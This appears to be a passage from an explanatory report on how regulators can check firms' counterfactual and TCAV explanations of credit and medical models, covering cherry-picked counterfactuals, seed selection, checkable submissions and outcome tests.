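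The claim of redundancy also goes a little too far. An examiner who can only submit queries has no substitute for a TCAV test, and a search for counterfactuals may find a problem that a fixed set of test applications misses. The paper partly concedes this by accepting that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods as long as she designs and runs them herself. Its objection is therefore to the firm's control over the explanation.

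Repeated contact may also help. According to the paper, people have a reason to explain themselves honestly when a false explanation would make others trust them less later. An applicant typically gets one letter, but a supervisor deals with the same bank for years and can punish it for misleading answers.

### Selective reporting

Hinns and colleagues give a precise definition of a cherry-picked counterfactual. Take all the counterfactuals $\mathcal{E}(x)$ that the firm's models and methods produce for a person $x$, and rank them by the firm's own measure of quality, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. A reported counterfactual $e$ is cherry-picked if it isn't first:

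$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

They illustrate the definition with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model refuses her a loan, and the firm finds five counterfactuals. The distances below are calculated after putting each feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €5,000 more income, permanent job, five years older | 3 | 1.500 |
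| €1,000 more income, permanent job, one year older | 3 | 1.025 |
| €10,000 more income, male, two years older | 3 | 1.470 |
| €5,000 more income, male, permanent job, five years older | 4 | 1.803 |

If the firm ranks counterfactuals by the number of changes, it has to report the first, which reveals that gender matters, but if it ranks them by distance, it reports the third, which does not reveal this. Both rules are common and defensible, so an examiner who learns the rule only after the firm has seen the candidates can't tell whether the firm picked it to suit the result. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for cases where a firm withholds part of the procedure it used.

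The definition doesn't cover every way of hiding a problem. A firm that openly rules out changes to gender from the start can always report the top-ranked counterfactual without revealing that gender matters. The examiner therefore has to review which changes the firm permits as well as the ranking.

### Three levels of access

What an examiner can verify depends on how much of the explanation specification the firm discloses:

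| Access | What the examiner has | What she can verify | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedural | model, code, data, settings, seeds and ranking rule, as stated by the firm | that each counterfactual is valid and ranks first under the stated rule | whether the firm tried other models, seeds or rules |
| Partial procedural | some of these, for example queries but no model, or code but no seeds | validity, if she can query the model, and whether the result is a plausible one | whether an odd result reflects selection or chance |
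| Explanations only | the reported counterfactuals | very little | almost everything, including validity |

Even someone who sees only the explanations can occasionally show that a firm's claim about its model is false. Suppose a bank says its model is linear, but tells a woman earning €40,000 that she would have got a loan with €60,000, and a man earning €60,000 that he would have got one with €40,000. In a linear model, more income either always raises the score or always lowers it, so the bank's model can't be linear. Hinns and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it is of little use for checking a flexible network, which could produce almost any pattern of explanations.

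Whether an auditor with full access can detect a manipulated explanation depends on the rule the firm claims to use for ranking counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues simulated a firm that explained a random forest's income predictions using DiCE's random search with ten seeds, which gave up to ten candidate counterfactuals per case. The firm secretly avoided candidates that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to report the nearest candidate, an auditor could find discrepancies by checking ten cases. When it claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the same ten cases showed no discrepancies because many candidates tied, but a check of 100 cases revealed eight.

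If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, an auditor who checks ten random cases will find none about 43% of the time, and could clear the firm as a result. The auditor needs to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An auditor with partial access can't tell from the average quality of the explanations whether the firm avoided sensitive features. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, varying the seed of the model or of the search between pairs. In each pair, one run was barred from using sensitive features and the other was not. The restricted search produced sparser explanations on average in 25 of the pairs. This happens because the search changes features at random and stops at the first success, so with fewer features to try, it may make fewer useless changes. Changing the seed often affected quality more than the restriction did.

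### Why a successful rerun proves so little

Suppose the firm gives the examiner everything she needs to rerun its search, and she gets the same counterfactual using the stated seed. She then knows that the stated procedure produces this result, but not how many other runs the firm discarded.

If a counterfactual search changes gender in 80% of runs, a firm that tries 20 seeds has a 99% chance of finding at least one that leaves gender unchanged. The firm can report that seed truthfully, and every rerun with it will give the same result. An examiner who instead runs the search with ten new seeds will almost certainly see gender change in at least one run.

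An examiner who finds a better counterfactual has shown that the firm didn't report the best one, but showing that no better one exists requires checking every candidate. The exact solvers described earlier can do this for linear models and small networks or tree ensembles. If the specification requires the provably nearest counterfactual, the runs the firm discarded no longer matter, because the model, the distance measure and the permitted changes determine the smallest distance.

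Firms can also distort explanations deliberately, in ways that someone who sees only the explanations may be unable to detect.

### Are technical explanations a "regulatory fiction"?

SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) draws on several recent papers to argue that explanations may satisfy the law yet be almost useless to the people who receive them. It reports that popular methods "cannot, by their mathematical nature" tell someone whether a decision about them was wrong. The papers themselves make narrower claims.

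The phrase "regulatory fiction" comes from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), where it means "a formal compliance with transparency requirements that lacks substantive effect". Górski's example is credit scoring, where he wants lenders to give a justification that connects the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms. He points out that nobody expects a judge to describe which of her neurons fired, but that she also can't just say an expert decided the case.

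Górski's paper is a legal argument and contains no new experiment. The user studies he cites found that lawyers struggled with highlighted text and other output from methods such as LIME and SHAP. That is a good reason not to send applicants a list of weights, but it isn't evidence that people would struggle with a sentence such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000". He accepts that explanations can reveal discrimination by age, or suggest that an applicant cancel her credit cards.

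His remedy also makes an examiner's job harder if it replaces technical evidence, because a bank could write a persuasive justification unrelated to what its model computed. The examiner can check the justification against the law, but needs access to the model to find out whether the justification is true.

The mathematical claim comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They start from the probability $p(x)$ that someone with features $x$ will repay, and the threshold $\tau$ the bank has chosen. The model only estimates $p(x)$. In their theorems, a refusal is wrong if the true probability $p(x)$ is above $\tau$.

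Suppose the model refuses an applicant with an income of £44,900 and approves one with £45,000, and assume that two such similar applicants deserve the same decision. The model must then be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval, so the refused applicant hasn't shown that her refusal was wrong. Similar applicants also may not deserve the same decision, since a lender can have a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, which looks for a rule that nearly always gives the same decision in nearby cases. Their theorems don't cover TCAV, but TCAV gives a score for a whole class, so it is even less able to show that one decision was wrong.

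The proofs are convincing for this meaning of "wrong", but Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the bank's own principles. A refusal can be based on an accurate prediction and still be unlawful. If gender helped to predict repayment, a model that used it might estimate every probability correctly. A counterfactual that changed only gender would then reveal no prediction error, but it would be strong evidence of discrimination.

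Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defend counterfactuals by requiring only that the evidence be strong enough to trigger a review of the decision, not to overturn it. By that standard, a job applicant can object if he would have been hired had he been white, even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the job.

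Sometimes the counterfactual is only part of what a complainant has to show. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who challenged employers' use of personality tests. His challenge required that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and had little or no bearing on his ability to do the job.

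It is hard to get the right counterfactual from a firm that would rather not supply it. A black woman might have got an interview if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a black man. With $k$ protected features that each have two values, there are $2^k - 1$ combinations of changes to try, or 1,023 for ten features. An examiner with automated access could easily run that many queries on an ordinary credit model, but an applicant couldn't.

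Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such limited access, mainly so that people can find out whether a mistake in their records changed the decision. They would also accept as evidence relevant facts that the model did not use and disagreement among equally well-supported models.

Disagreement among equally defensible models doesn't give the probability that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a bank trains 100 such versions of its model, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 versions are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A randomly chosen version therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. But she knows the deployed version refused her, so it is wrong only if approval is correct, and the count doesn't show whether it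 is. The disagreement is still a good reason to review her case, provided the bank didn't choose the versions with her in mind.

### What a checkable submission would contain

A firm can make its explanations easier to check by giving the examiner the full specification before it computes any of them. For counterfactuals, the submission should contain:

| Item | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, with a way to confirm that it is the one in use | The firm explains a simplified copy or a different model |
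| The permitted changes to each feature | A ban on changing gender keeps it out of every explanation |
| The distance function and the data used to scale it | Different data can make another counterfactual the nearest |
| The ranking rule, including how to break ties | The firm chooses a convenient rule afterwards |
| The search method, settings and number of model evaluations | A short or weak search misses closer counterfactuals |
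| Seeds chosen by the examiner | The firm repeats a random search until it likes the result |
| Every candidate, and every failed search | The firm withholds an inconvenient result |
| A separate search over protected features, alone and combined | A counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged says nothing about whether gender mattered |
| Query access for reruns | The examiner can't otherwise confirm validity |

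Hinns and colleagues recommend stating the search budget in evaluations or iterations, because the same time limit allows more searching on a faster computer.

A submission based on TCAV needs different items:

| Item | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, with results for any retrained version | An effect can change sign after retraining |
| The concept examples and their sources, with a second set from elsewhere | The CAV represents a clinic's camera or a related concept |
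| The random or contrast examples, and how the firm drew them | The score depends on the sample and the contrast |
| Every concept and layer tested | Results can differ between layers, and many tests produce false positives |
| The estimator (a type of classifier or the difference of means) | A classifier's CAV can tilt away from the concept |
| The number of runs and examples per run, with all scores and seeds | The firm reports only its best run |
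| Accuracy on new examples and the size of the sensitivities | The layer doesn't encode the concept, or the class barely uses it |
| Access to activations and gradients | The examiner can't rerun the test with queries alone |

The full list of runs matters because a firm could make a neutral concept look important by reporting only the highest-scoring run. If single-run scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15 and follow a bell curve, the highest of ten will average about 0.73.

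An examiner can't judge how stable an average is from the total number of random pictures alone. Two runs of 1,000 and 40 runs of 50 both use 2,000 pictures, but their averages wouldn't be equally stable.

Neither list stops a firm from trying out specifications privately and submitting whichever gave the best results. The examiner can reduce that advantage by choosing new cases, seeds and concept examples after the submission. Hinns and colleagues would have regulators set standard specifications for each field. In banking, these would cover the ranking rule, the permitted changes, the search method and the type of model. A poor standard would hide the same problem at every bank, so examiners should still be free to run other tests.

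### Testing outcomes directly

An examiner with query access can also change the recorded gender on a random sample of refused applications and count how many the model then approves. If she tests 300 and the model still refuses them all, she can be 95% confident that the change would reverse fewer than about 1% of refusals. The firm's choice of explanation doesn't affect this result, provided the firm gives her the real model and she draws the sample herself.

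This test is a set of counterfactual queries, but it measures how often the decision changes instead of providing one example. It does not detect a model that infers gender from other entries. To detect that, the examiner can compare approval rates between men and women, either among all applicants or only among those who would repay. The second comparison is difficult because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A medical device manufacturer can have specialists check the patients its system cleared, so accuracy tests are usually more complete for medical devices.

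Outcome tests show that a problem exists and how large it is, but they may not reveal the cause. If a retinal network does badly at one hospital, a concept test could suggest that the network responds to the make of camera, and the examiner could then measure accuracy separately for each make. Group results also can't settle an individual complaint, because a lender with equal approval rates for men and women may still have refused one woman because of her gender.

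### Models that people can read

If a model is interpretable by design, the examiner can inspect the rule itself. In the loan model from earlier examples, she can see at once that gender isn't an input, which no set of explanations from a complex network could establish as firmly. She can also use an exact solver to check whether the firm's list of alternatives is complete.

The firm still chooses which features to include, and one of them may stand in for gender or race. It may have picked this model from several that were equally accurate, and it can tell the applicant about only one of her options. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) says such models should be harder to manipulate, but its researchers knew of no study that had tested them where interests conflict.

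Switching would reduce accuracy more in some tasks than in others. Górski reports that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, so a requirement to use them might change little in lending. The loss would be larger in medical imaging, where the inputs are pixels. In the retinal study described earlier, the model that graded eyes from named concepts was clearly less accurate than the ordinary network.
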